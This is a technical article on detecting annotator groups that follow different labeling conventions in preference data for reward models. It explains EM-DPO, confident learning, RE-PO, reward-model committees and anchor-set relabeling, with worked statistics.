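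The reference labels for each annotator should come from other annotators, because including an annotator's own labels in the consensus inflates their agreement with it. If most people in the pool follow a convention that the developer does not want, the annotators with 10% accuracy may be the ones following the target standard. The developer can use labels from an anchor set to identify which group follows that standard.

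The complete matrix contains more information than the accuracy. Suppose the reference labels favor complying with a locked-out homeowner and refusing a burglar. An annotator who usually refuses both will match only about 10% of the reference labels for compliance but 90% of those for refusal. An annotator who matches 10% of each usually refuses the homeowner and helps the burglar. Few people would choose that policy, so a misread instruction or a column swapped during conversion is more likely.

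Splitting the data by region leaves fewer labels in each estimate. An annotator with 100 labels has about 20 on refusals. An annotator following the opposite rule would match the reference on about 2 of those 20. Someone guessing would match 2 or fewer only about 0.02% of the time, so the reversal is clear. With 30 labels, only 6 are on refusals, and someone guessing would match one or none of them 11% of the time.

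### One truth per known group

If the developer already knows the groups, such as vendors or guideline versions, a model can estimate a separate true label for each group. Ivey and colleagues' NUTMEG model does this. It assumes that annotator j gives their group's true label with probability θ_j and otherwise follows a personal habit, such as always picking A. A careful annotator from a small group can then have a high θ_j even when most of the pool disagrees with them.

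In the simulations, the estimated θ_j correlated at 0.81 with annotators' real competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one truth for everyone. The minority's opinions were still harder to recover than the majority's. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item recovered its opinions with 92% accuracy. At 10%, even 15 labels per item were too few. An item labeled by five randomly chosen annotators has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including nobody from a group that small. Assigning some of the minority's members to every contested pair would cost much less than adding labels from random annotators.

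Ivey and colleagues also tested the model on real ratings, grouping annotators by demographics. Classifiers trained on the model's labels predicted each group's politeness judgments better than classifiers trained on standard aggregated labels or raw labels. They found no significant difference for offensiveness and concluded that the groups probably did not differ systematically in how they judged it. Annotators in the same demographic group do not necessarily share a labeling rule.

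### Finding groups from agreement

When the groups are unknown, the simplest approach is to compare annotators directly. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) calculates how often each pair of annotators agrees on the items they both labeled, then passes the resulting table to a clustering algorithm such as k-means with a preset number of clusters.

Grouping annotators by how often they agree works well when everyone labels the same items, but preference datasets seldom have that much overlap. If two people each label 300 randomly chosen pairs out of 10,000, they share 9 on average. If the conflict region holds 6% of the pairs, only about half a shared pair falls there on average, so nearly all of their measured agreement comes from unrelated pairs, such as those about cake recipes. Calculating agreement only within the suspected region excludes those pairs but leaves almost nothing to compare.

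Many datasets have only one label per pair, so agreement between annotators can't be calculated. Dawid-Skene fails too, because when an annotator picks A half the time, the labels are equally likely whether the annotator is labeling a balanced set perfectly or choosing at random. Comparing annotators who never saw the same pair requires a model that generalizes between similar pairs, as a reward model does.

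### EM-DPO step by step

Chidambaram and colleagues replace the single truth with several annotator types, each with its own reward function. Their algorithm builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more probable the trained model makes it than the original model did:

score_k(x, y) = β × log( π_k(y given x) / π_0(y given x) )

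where π_k is the language model for type k, π_0 is the original model and β is a constant. Putting these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula gives P_k, the probability of a label under type k. A developer who only wants to find groups could use separate reward heads instead, since the grouping step needs nothing but these probabilities.

EM-DPO then works as follows:

1. Choose a number of types K, make K copies of the language model and set each type's share w_k to 1/K.
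2. E-step: for each annotator i, calculate the probability of belonging to type k from all of that person's labels: γ_ik = w_k × Π_j P_k(label j of annotator i) / Σ_m [ w_m × Π_j P_m(label j of annotator i) ].
3. M-step: set w_k to the average of γ_ik over annotators, and train copy k on everyone's labels, with each label from annotator i weighted by γ_ik.
4. Repeat the E-step and the M-step. Chidambaram and colleagues ran five rounds.

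MiCRo, from the first screen, sets its mixture of heads based on the prompt and its context, so it can treat two labels from the same annotator as unrelated. EM-DPO assigns each annotator to a type, using all their labels as evidence.

Evidence about an annotator's type builds up quickly. Suppose that on lock-picking pairs the first type favors compliance 80% of the time and the second type 20%. Each label is then four times more likely under one type than under the other. If the types are equally common, an annotator who chooses compliance once has an 80% probability of being the first type. For an annotator who chooses compliance four times and refusal once, the odds are 4⁴ / 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98%.

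Labels outside the conflict region don't help identify an annotator's type, because they are equally likely under both types. If 6% of an annotator's 50 labels fall in the region, only about three are informative. Assigning someone to a rare type also takes more evidence. If the second type makes up 10% of annotators and someone's only informative label favors refusal, the odds that they belong to that type are only 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

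### How well EM-DPO performed

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated users from four countries, using GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international polling questions. Each user answered 32 questions by drawing from their country's poll results. For example, 84% of simulated Mexicans supported using the army against drug traffickers. The researchers trained on 1,500 users without telling the algorithm their countries, then measured how often the best-matching model predicted each country's choices:

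| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| k-means groups, one model each | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| One model per country, countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO beat the single model for Britain and Pakistan and did slightly worse for Indonesia and Mexico. The reported settings include 256 evaluation examples, which would give each figure a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the table shows no clear winner. Even when the countries were known, accuracy improved by only about one point on average, so there was little to gain from grouping.

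The researchers put more emphasis on the reward margin, the average score difference between the chosen and rejected answers. EM-DPO had the largest margins in all four countries, even compared with the models trained with known countries. They suggest that the method found structure within the countries. But larger margins without higher accuracy could also mean that the models were just more confident, perhaps because of the repeated rounds of training.

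In the personality experiment described earlier, a single model scored 53.2% and 51.2% on the two opposed personalities, about the same on average as EM-DPO with two-way choices. On the third personality, the single model scored 66.6%, higher than EM-DPO with two-way choices (65.1%) or three-way choices (63.4%).

In both experiments, the researchers evaluated the models and not the assignment of people to groups. The assignment matters more to a developer who wants to know which annotators follow a different guideline. A simple way to test it is to create a known conflict by reversing the refusal labels of 20 annotators in a copy of the data, and then to count how many of them end up in the same group.

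### Choosing the number of types

Adding types always allows a closer fit to the training labels, so developers have to choose the number of types using labels held out of training. Chidambaram and colleagues used a validation set with many preferences from a few varied users. Accuracy showed no trend as they added types, but the reward margins peaked or leveled off at four in both experiments, so they chose four. This matched the number of countries in one experiment, but the other had only three personalities. The chosen number is therefore not a reliable count of the conventions in a pool.

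Another option is to hold out some labels from every annotator, estimate each person's type from the rest, and predict the held-out labels. Suppose two equally common types favor compliance on lock-picking pairs 80% and 20% of the time. A single model for everyone would predict 50%, for an average log loss of 0.69. Using one earlier lock-picking label from the same annotator raises the chance of predicting the next one correctly to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% and lowers the loss to 0.63. With many earlier labels, the loss approaches 0.50. If adding a third type does not lower the held-out loss, there is little reason to keep it.

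Tian and Zhu's schools-of-thought method avoids choosing the number of groups in advance by using a Dirichlet process, a statistical model in which that number can grow with the data. However, every worker in their design completes every task. They also bundle several questions into each task, because a question with only two possible answers can split workers into at most two groups.

*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) describes using one reward model for each of a few groups as a compromise between one model for everyone and one per person. Two or three groups are a sensible starting point for detecting conventions. A conflict that appears only when annotators are split into ten groups probably involves very few people, and reading their labels may be quicker than modeling them.

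### Starting points and annotators with few labels

EM algorithms can converge on a poor solution if they start from a bad initial guess. In Dawid-Skene, swapping the two true labels and the rows of every confusion matrix leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a random start may end with A and B swapped. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) prevents this by starting with matrices in which nearly every annotator is nearly always right. In its experiments, that start fit validation data better than the best of 30 random starts. However, it assumes that most annotators are correct.

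EM-DPO cannot separate annotators if its K copies start out identical, because every type then gives each label the same probability. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start with groups from k-means clustering. Their k-means baseline represents each user by the average embedding of the responses that user preferred. Embeddings mostly reflect topic, as Kostolansky found when clustering HH-RLHF pairs, so starting from such groups may separate people who label code from people who label medical questions.

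Starting with groups based on behavior in the suspected region is safer, for example by putting annotators who pick refusals more often than average in one group and the rest in the other. The developer should also run the algorithm from several random groupings, keep the run with the lowest held-out loss, and check whether the other runs with low loss put the same people together. If two runs fit equally well but group people differently, neither grouping is reliable.

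Annotators with few labels are a problem for all of these models. Huang and colleagues found a tail of MultiPref annotators with reliability scores below 0.4 and traced it mainly to people who had labeled very few pairs. An annotator who gave only two labels, both against the consensus, gets an estimated accuracy of 0%. Adding one imaginary correct label and one imaginary wrong one raises the estimate to 1/4, or 25%. Adding ten imaginary labels instead, nine of them correct, raises it to 9/12, or 75%. The imaginary labels represent how accurate the developer expects a typical annotator to be, and they affect the estimate less as real labels accumulate.

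Annotators whose type is uncertain are usually better left unassigned. If a few workers produced most of the labels, as in HH-RLHF, the developer can concentrate on them and leave out anyone whose probability of belonging to a type is between, say, 10% and 90%. Annotators can also change their rule when the guidelines change. The developer can allow for this by treating each annotator as a separate person under each guideline version, but this leaves fewer labels for each one.

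Missing annotator IDs are harder to work around. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in its pair's list as a stand-in for the annotator. The estimated reliabilities ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 across six positions, and training on the resulting labels improved most benchmark scores. But one position can contain labels from many people, so opposite conventions could cancel out within it.

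### Telling a shared standard from a shared topic

EM-DPO assumes that an annotator's type is independent of the prompts they receive, so the probability of the prompts cancels out of the E-step. If annotators chose their own tasks, or one vendor handled the coding questions, this assumption fails and the groups may be unrelated to labeling standards.

Suppose one copy of the model starts with more of the coding annotators. It gets better at coding pairs and gives their labels an average probability of 80%, while the other copy gives them 65%. Each coding label then favors the first type by a factor of 0.80 / 0.65 = 1.23. After 20 such labels, the odds are about 64 to 1, as strong as in the lock-picking example, even though no annotators have disagreed. The next M-step trains the first copy on still more coding pairs, which widens the gap. In a pool like HH-RLHF, whose two tasks have almost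 no topics in common, the algorithm could group annotators by task instead of by standard.

One can check whether the groups reflect topic assignment by predicting each annotator's group from their prompts alone. If the prediction is no better than chance, topic assignment probably doesn't explain the groups. If it is accurate, the grouping is not evidence of different standards, though the groups might still have them, since a vendor can have both its own topics and its own guidelines.

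The developer can then recalculate each annotator's type probabilities using only topics that both groups labeled, with each topic weighted equally. Groups that exist only because of coding questions should disappear, as their members' probabilities move back toward the types' overall shares. Groups with opposite rules on lock-picking should remain. On the shared topics, each group's reward model should also do worse than chance on the other group's held-out labels within the conflict region. Outside that region, it should do about as well on the other group's labels as on its own group's.

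The developer can also run EM on the artificial labels that gave a reference value for r² in the first screen, keeping the record of who labeled which pair. Any groups found in these labels can come only from topic assignment and chance. If two types lower the held-out loss by 0.020 on the real labels and by 0.018 on the artificial ones, a second standard explains very little of the improvement. An improvement of only 0.002 on the artificial labels would make a second standard a much more likely explanation for the real groups.

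The developer can then compare the groups that pass these checks with other information about the annotators. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) clusters people by how they label and only afterward matches the clusters to recorded traits, because people who share a trait often disagree. If a group consists mostly of people trained on an older guideline, that guideline probably explains their shared standard, and the developer can read it to check. If the group matches nothing on record, its members may share an unwritten rule or just a taste, and the developer can't tell which from their labels alone.

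## Using label-error detection, and why it can miss a convention

Label-error detection flags labels to which a trained model gives a low probability. It works on one label at a time and needs no annotator IDs, so a developer can run it on almost any merged file. However, it can miss a rival convention, because a model trained on the pool may have learned that convention and so give its labels a high probability. A model trained on other data is also an imperfect check, because it reflects the convention in that data.

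### Confident learning step by step

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021), in *Confident Learning*, developed a method for classification data, such as photographs labeled by animal, and released it as a software package called cleanlab. The only inputs are the labels and a model's predicted probabilities. The method has four steps:

1. Predict every label out of sample. Split the data into four parts, train on three and predict the fourth, and rotate until every item has probabilities from a model that never saw its label.
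2. Set a threshold t_j for each class j. This is the average predicted probability of class j over the items labeled j.
3. Count the items in a matrix. An item labeled i goes into cell (i, j) if its predicted probability of class j is at least t_j. If several classes pass, the most probable one counts. If none passes, the item stays out of the matrix.
4. Flag the items in the off-diagonal cells, where i and j differ.

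Suppose a model gives photographs labeled "leopard" an average 90% probability of being leopards, and photographs labeled "jaguar" an average 60% probability of being jaguars. The method flags a photograph labeled "leopard" that has a 65% probability of being a jaguar, because 65% is above the 60% threshold for jaguars. It doesn't flag a photograph labeled "jaguar" that has a 65% probability of being a leopard, because 65% is below the 90% threshold for leopards. A rule that flagged every label with a probability below 50% would flag both, but the thresholds correct for this model's tendency to give high probabilities to "leopard".

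The method estimates the total number of errors by scaling each row of counts so that it sums to the number of items with that label. If 1,000 photographs carry the label "leopard", and the matrix counts 720 of them as leopards and 80 as jaguars, the estimate is 900 leopards and 100 jaguars.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the flagged items can be exactly the mislabeled ones even if the predicted probabilities are somewhat wrong, as long as no probability is off by enough to fall on the wrong side of its threshold. The proof also requires that leopards be labeled "leopard" at a higher rate than any other animal is. It assumes that every item has one true label and that the chance of a labeling error depends only on the item's true class. Under the second assumption, a leopard is as likely to be labeled "jaguar" in a sharp photograph as in a blurred one.

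### When the classes are only positions

For a preference pair, the classes are "first response better" and "second response better", which describe positions on a screen. If a file always lists the chosen response first, every pair has the same class, so the developer has to shuffle the order before starting. Under the assumption about errors, every label then has the same chance of being wrong, apart from the effect of habits such as clicking the first response. A rival convention violates this assumption because its departures from the target standard are concentrated in the conflict region. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried traditional methods for noisy labels and similarly considered them poorly suited to preferences because they typically ignore differences between individual pairs.

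With photographs, the matrix can expose a conflict over labeling rules. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 images of missiles in ImageNet, a large image collection, had the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so the two labels differ mainly in how specific they are, and all 645 images fall into one cell. The matrix for preference pairs has only two off-diagonal cells, and a conflict over refusals would spread evenly across both because the refusal is equally likely to be in either position. If the developer puts the refusal first in every pair that contrasts one with a compliant reply, a surplus in one cell shows whether the flagged labels favor refusal or compliance.

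### Two cases with a 20% minority convention

Suppose two conventions give opposite labels on every pair in a topic, and 20% of the labels follow the minority convention. The result of label-error detection then depends on whether the model can distinguish the pairs with those labels from the rest.

In the first case, nothing in the prompts or responses gives them away. The best the model can do is to predict the majority's choice with 80% probability on every pair. Among the labels in either class, 80% come from the majority and have a predicted probability of 0.8, while 20% come from the minority and have 0.2. The threshold for both classes is therefore

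0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The method flags every minority label because the opposite label has a probability of 0.8, which clears the threshold. It flags none of the majority's labels. It would flag the same labels if the 20% were random slips, or if the minority were the only annotators following the target standard. In the latter case, a developer who removed the flagged labels would delete the correct ones.

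In the second case, the minority labels are on prompts with a recognizable style, perhaps because one vendor's staff wrote short questions without punctuation. The model learns the minority's rule for those prompts and the majority's rule for the rest. If 5% of the labels in each group are slips and the model gives 95% probability to the label that follows the group's rule, the threshold is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.91.

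| | Model cannot recognize the minority's pairs | Model recognizes them by prompt style |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label under the minority's rule | 20% | 95% |
| Threshold | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Labels flagged on the minority's pairs | All that follow the minority's rule | Only slips from that rule |

When an annotator who follows the minority's rule misapplies it, the resulting label is the one the majority would have given. If the majority follows the target standard, the method has flagged the only labels on those prompts that meet that standard.

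HH-RLHF resembles the second case, because reward models can infer the labeling objective from its prompts. Most real pools probably lie between the two cases, with a model that recognizes only some of the minority's pairs.

Even in the first case, the method can miss the minority if the developer calculates the thresholds over the whole pool. Suppose the topic makes up 6% of the pairs, and the model is 95% confident and right 95% of the time on the rest. The threshold rises to 0.94 × 0.905 + 0.06 × 0.68 = 0.89. A prediction of 80% no longer reaches it, so the method flags none of the minority labels. Calculating the thresholds separately for each topic avoids this.

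### Reward gaps averaged over several models

Detectors built for preference data usually start from the reward gap, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. A negative gap means the model scored the rejected response higher, contrary to the label. In terms of this gap, confident learning with a threshold of 0.68 flags pairs with gaps of −0.75 or lower.

A single reward model's gaps depend partly on chance, such as the order of the training data, so Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs in different orders and averaged their gaps. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. Some of these pairs are clearly mislabeled. When a user asked how to study for a test efficiently, the chosen reply was "That's a tough one" and the rejected reply was a paragraph of practical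 advice. The average gap for that pair was −5.86.

To check the measure, they had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, sorted the pairs by gap, and compared GPT-4's labels with the original ones in groups of 500. The labels matched on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest gaps, 54.4% in the group closest to zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest. The gap therefore predicts quite well where GPT-4 will disagree with the annotators, but GPT-4's preferences are not necessarily the target standard.

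Reward models trained on only the lowest 20% of pairs did worse than chance on the validation set. A coherent rival rule could explain this, but so could random labeling errors. If a detector selects the mislabeled pairs, their labels are all reversed, so a model trained on them learns to reverse every preference.

Averaging over ten models does not help with the second case either, because all ten learn from the same pool. They can all learn the minority's rule for its own prompts, and their average gap on those prompts will then be positive. Calculating the gaps out of sample, as in confident learning, is also safer because a large model can memorize wrong labels in its training data.

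*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an open reward model, one of which had also trained on HH-RLHF. Training on the dataset reduced the share of its labels that the model contradicted from 43% to 26%. That 26% consisted of 18% that both versions contradicted and 8% that only the version trained on HH-RLHF contradicted. GPT-4 Turbo, judging helpfulness and harmlessness, agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both versions agreed with it, but on only 34% of the pairs where both contradicted it.

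Revel and colleagues infer that the two models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the interpretation reflected in the human labels. In those cases, the human labels could be mistaken, or the annotators could have been following a different rule. Agreement between two models is equally likely under either explanation, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

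### RE-PO's confidence in each label

If annotator IDs are available, a detector can take into account who gave a label. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that every pair has one preference free of noise and that annotator k reports it with probability η_k, the annotator's reliability. If the model gives the recorded label a probability p, the probability that the label is correct is

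w = p × η_k / (p × η_k + (1 − p) × (1 − η_k))

At the start of training, p is close to 0.5 and w is close to the annotator's reliability. If the model later gives a label a probability of 5% and the annotator's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 0.32. For an annotator with a reliability of 0.6, w is 0.07.

The algorithm alternates between calculating w for every label and updating the annotators' reliabilities and the model. An annotator's new reliability is the average w of their labels. The model trains on each label with weight w and on the opposite label with weight 1 − w, so a label with w below 0.5 trains the model to prefer the option the annotator rejected. Reliability plays the same role as in Crowd-BT, but the probabilities come from a language model, which can generalize between pairs.

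Now suppose an annotator follows the majority's rule on 80% of pairs and the opposite rule on the other 20%, and the model has learned the majority's rule. Suppose also that it gives the first group of labels a probability of 95% and the second group 5%. With the model held fixed, the annotator's reliability settles at 0.83, which looks respectable, but the second group of labels gets a w of 0.21. Training then pushes the model mostly toward the reverse of those labels, so the algorithm in effect relabels the second convention under the first, even though nobody chose to do this.

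Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's probabilities match the true preferences exactly. In a test with artificial errors, the estimates also closely followed the true reliabilities. But those errors were random, so the test doesn't show how the method handles labels that follow a different convention.

On MultiPref, most annotators had estimated reliabilities close to 1, but a minority had much lower ones. This minority remained when the researchers changed the starting reliability from 0.80 to 0.99. They describe these annotators as noisy, although a group with its own convention would also receive low values.

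Training with RE-PO on MultiPref raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.7% to 41.1%. An AI judge scores this benchmark, so removing a convention that the judge rates poorly could raise the win rate, just as removing errors could. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the starting model is badly misaligned, the algorithm could place high confidence in incorrect labels. A starting model that favors the wrong convention would be enough to cause this.

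### Voting by a committee of outside models

An outside reward model has not trained on the pool, so it cannot have learned a minority's rule from that pool's prompts. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used eight of them, all with high scores on RewardBench. Each model voted for a label if it gave the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one. These are the results on HH-RLHF:

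| Models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness portion | Harmlessness portion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% |

For 39% of the harmlessness labels and 21% of the helpfulness labels, at most three models agreed with the label. A developer who saw only the overall figure of about 26% would miss this difference.

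To find out why, the researchers had three people review 160 pairs, 40 from each row of the table, and then coded the reasons for disagreement. The reviewers could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. When no model agreed with the label and the reviewers also opposed it, 64% of cases were clear labeling mistakes, and only 6% came from different criteria, such as preferring a direct answer over a follow-up question. When the reviewers disagreed with one another, 29% of cases came from different criteria and another 37% from different thresholds for the same criteria.

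Unanimous votes against a label are therefore a reasonable way to find mistakes, but a search for conventions should include the pairs on which the committee splits. However, the 64% figure comes from at most 40 pairs. The reviewers also had no strict definition of "better", so they could have classed labels that followed an unfamiliar rule as mistakes.

Many of the split votes in the harmlessness portion had another cause. Reviewers often marked both responses as bad, an option that neither the reward models nor the original annotators had. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) found that some of the labels a later committee flagged were correct. They acknowledge that their benchmark of detectors cannot measure missed errors or false alarms.

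### Outside models have conventions too

If eight models each erred independently on 20% of pairs, all eight would reject a correct label only about three times in a million (0.2⁸). But reward models often learn from the same public datasets, so they may share a convention and reject the same correct labels, a problem that adding more models of the same kind wouldn't fix.

Choosing a committee's models by benchmark score can make them even more alike. RewardBench includes tests of whether a model favors refusing dangerous requests. Reward models trained only on the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF almost never passed one of these tests, so a committee picked from the top of the leaderboard is unlikely to include a model with the helpfulness-only convention. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may differ from true human preferences.

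The same problem affects checks of whole datasets. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a separate reward model to score the pairs in five public datasets. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), its scores matched only 70–80% of the labels. They matched more often on a set of coding pairs, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to recognize. A brief comparison with a second reward model gave similar results.

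Many of the 20–30% of labels flagged in the four datasets may be correct. Suppose 90% of the labels are correct and the checking model picks the correct response 85% of the time, with independent errors. The model and the labels will agree on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% of pairs. The label is right and the model wrong on 13.5% of pairs, and the reverse is true on 8.5%, so more than 60% of the flagged labels would be correct. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some labels may be arbitrary choices between nearly identical responses, which would also lower the agreement rate without a rival convention.

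### Checking the pool against the target standard

To fix this, the developer can train the checking model only on the anchor set, or on other data known to follow the target standard, so that it cannot learn the rival convention from the pool. The checking model should start from a general language model, because an existing reward model would already have learned the convention in its own training data. The developer then scores every pair in the pool with the checking model and records whether the scores contradict the label.

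A model trained on a few hundred or a few thousand pairs will make many mistakes, so its verdict on a single pair means little. Averages are more informative. Suppose the model picks the right response on 70% of held-out anchor pairs about refusals, and a share ρ of a source's labels in that topic depart from the target standard. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model will contradict the source's labels at a rate of

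d = 0.7ρ + 0.3(1 − ρ)

In general, with accuracy a, the developer can estimate ρ from

ρ = (d − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

| Source | Labels that the model contradicts | Estimated share that depart from the target standard |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 | 34% | 10% |
| Vendor 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Vendor 3 | 66% | 90% |

If vendors 1 and 3 supply equally many labels, a contradicted label is only about twice as likely to come from vendor 3 as from vendor 1. But with 100 refusal pairs from each vendor, the 32-point difference between them is almost five standard errors. Vendor 3 appears to apply the opposite rule. Vendor 2's staff might be guessing about refusals, or half of them might follow each rule. Averaging by annotator can distinguish these explanations, because guessing would put every annotator near 50%, while two rules would put each annotator near 34% or 66%.

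The estimates depend on the measured accuracy. If the model is actually right on 75% of refusal pairs, vendor 3's estimated share falls from 90% to 82%. Accuracy also has to be measured on the same topic, since a model may do much better on recipes than on refusals. The model's errors may also not be independent of a vendor's. If both favor long answers, their shared mistakes will count as agreement and the estimate for that vendor will be too low.

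The developer can also use logistic regression to relate the contradictions to several features at once, along with source and annotator. Revel and colleagues did this with 19 features of the responses in HH-RLHF. Contradictions were more likely when the chosen response had an undesirable feature, such as revealing private information, or when the rejected response had a desirable one. But their model was trained on HH-RLHF, so it had already learned much of what the annotators preferred. With a model trained only on the anchor set, the same regression would show which features are associated with departures from the target standard.

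Influence functions, another way to use trusted data, estimate how much each training label affects a reward model's performance without retraining the model for every label. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used them to detect common labeler biases and to help labelers bring their strategies closer to those of experts. If the developer measures performance on the anchor set, labels from a rival convention should tend to lower it, even where a model trained on the pool predicts them well. Influence estimates are also more reliable when averaged over a source or an annotator. *CleanRM* (2026) likewise combines noisy feedback with a small amount of clean feedback, but it uses judgments of single responses instead of pairs.

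An anchor set helps only with the kinds of prompts it contains. In the second case, the developer would need anchor pairs in the minority's style of prompt, labeled under the target standard. Without them, the checking model may be unreliable on those prompts and contradict about half of the labels, whichever rule the annotators followed. Drawing anchor pairs from every source reduces this risk and lets the developer test an outside reward model before relying on it. If that model agrees with 90% of the anchor labels on ordinary requests but only 40% on refusals, it may be useful for finding slips in the labels on ordinary requests, but its disagreement with a label on a refusal should not count as evidence that the label is wrong.

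## Confirming that a suspect subset follows a different standard

A subset flagged by the methods above, such as one vendor's labels on refusals, may follow a different standard, but a file error, careless work or personal taste could produce a similar signal. The most direct check is to have trained people relabel a random sample of the subset under the target standard without seeing the original labels. If the two sets of labels agree much less than half the time, the original labels mostly contradict the standard. The original annotators' reasons and consistency then help show whether they meant to label that way.

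### Reversed columns and misread scales

A script that swaps the chosen and rejected columns makes a file look as if it follows the opposite convention. But a swap reverses every label, while a rival convention reverses only those in the conflict region. To tell them apart, the developer can collect 50 or so pairs on which any sensible convention would agree, such as a working recipe against gibberish. If the gibberish is marked as chosen, the columns are probably reversed. If these pairs are labeled correctly and only the labels on refusals are reversed, the columns are probably in the right order. This mistake is easy to make with HH-RLHF because Anthropic reversed the red-teamers' picks before releasing them, and reversing them again creates a conflict that no annotator intended.

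Misread scales are harder to notice because they may affect only some scores. In the UltraFeedback dataset, an AI judge wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score. Staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling software, sorted the chosen responses by rating and found bad ones at the top. Some had the highest possible score, 10, but a highly negative critique. The staff reported the bug and narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples. Comparing scores with written comments is a quick check for any dataset that has both.

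Argilla then picked winners by the average of four other ratings (helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness), which changed the chosen response in about half of the cases. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, so the faulty examples can explain only a small part of that change. The rest presumably occurred because the two scores rank responses differently. Anyone who converts scores into pairs therefore chooses a labeling convention. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) examines whether UltraFeedback's chosen and rejected labels reflect a general notion of quality or one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Benchmarks may not reveal the difference between conventions. Argilla's model scored 91.4% on AlpacaEval and 7.30 on MT-Bench, while a model that differed only in its preference data scored 90.6% and 7.34.

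### Building an anchor set

Once the file looks sound, the developer can build an anchor set:

1. Write down the target standard, with rulings on cases in the suspected conflict region, such as a lock-picking question from a locked-out homeowner.
2. Draw pairs at random from the suspect subset, from the same topic in a trusted source, and from other topics in the suspect source.
3. Mix the pairs, hide the original labels and sources, and randomize the order of the responses.
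4. Have two trained annotators label every pair independently, with separate options for "equally good" and "the standard does not decide".
5. Have a third person settle their disagreements by referring to the written standard, and keep the first-round labels as a record of how hard the standard is to apply.

The subset must be defined by source, topic or annotator. If a label-error detector picked the pairs, relabelers would contradict most of the labels even if the errors were only random mistakes.

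The two comparison samples help to interpret a low result. Leaving out the pairs that the relabelers called ties or undecided, the agreement rates might be:

| Sample | Agreement with the new labels |
|---|---|
| Suspect source, refusals | 35% |
| Trusted source, refusals | 80% |
| Suspect source, other topics | 80% |

If the relabelers had also agreed with only 35% of the trusted refusal labels, they might have misread the standard, or the trusted source might not follow it. If agreement had also been 35% on the other topics, a reversed column would be more likely. The trusted sample also provides the expected agreement, 80%, for the formula used earlier with a checking model. With a contradiction rate of 65%, the estimated share of refusal labels that depart from the target standard is (0.65 − 0.20) / (2 × 0.80 − 1) = 75%.

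### What 35% agreement shows

If relabelers agree with 35 of 100 original labels, the 95% interval is

0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100) = 0.35 ± 0.093

or about 26% to 44%. This excludes 50%, the rate that guessing would produce.

As in the transfer test between sources, independent random errors can't push agreement below half. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who labels a share η of pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. The chance of agreeing with an expert is

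(1 + c × η) / 2

where c measures how far careful annotators and experts lean the same way. For each pair, it is 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½), where p and q are the probabilities that a careful annotator and the expert pick the first response. The developer averages this over all pairs. If the refusal comes first and both groups choose it 90% of the time, c is 4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. If the annotators choose it only 10% of the time, c is −0.64.

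| | Careful on every pair | Careful on half | Always guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators lean the same way as experts | 82% | 66% | 50% |
| Annotators lean the opposite way | 18% | 34% | 50% |

Careless labeling only moves agreement toward 50%, so a true rate of 35% requires opposed preferences or a consistent mistake, such as misreading which response to pick. The bottom row shows that strongly opposed annotators who guess half the time would produce a rate close to 35%.

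The number of pairs needed depends on the true agreement rate, q. For an 80% chance of excluding 50%, the developer needs about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (0.5 − q)]²

| True agreement | Pairs to relabel |
|---|---|
| 25% | 29 |
| 35% | 85 |
| 40% | 194 |
| 45% | 782 |

These numbers hold only if every pair adds independent evidence. If 100 pairs come from five annotators, they mostly reflect how those five people label. When labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, 20 pairs from each of five people carry as much information about the source as 100 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 21 independent pairs. The interval around 35% then runs from about 15% to 55% and no longer excludes guessing. At the same correlation, two pairs from each of 50 people are equivalent to 83 independent pairs, and the interval is 25% to 45%.

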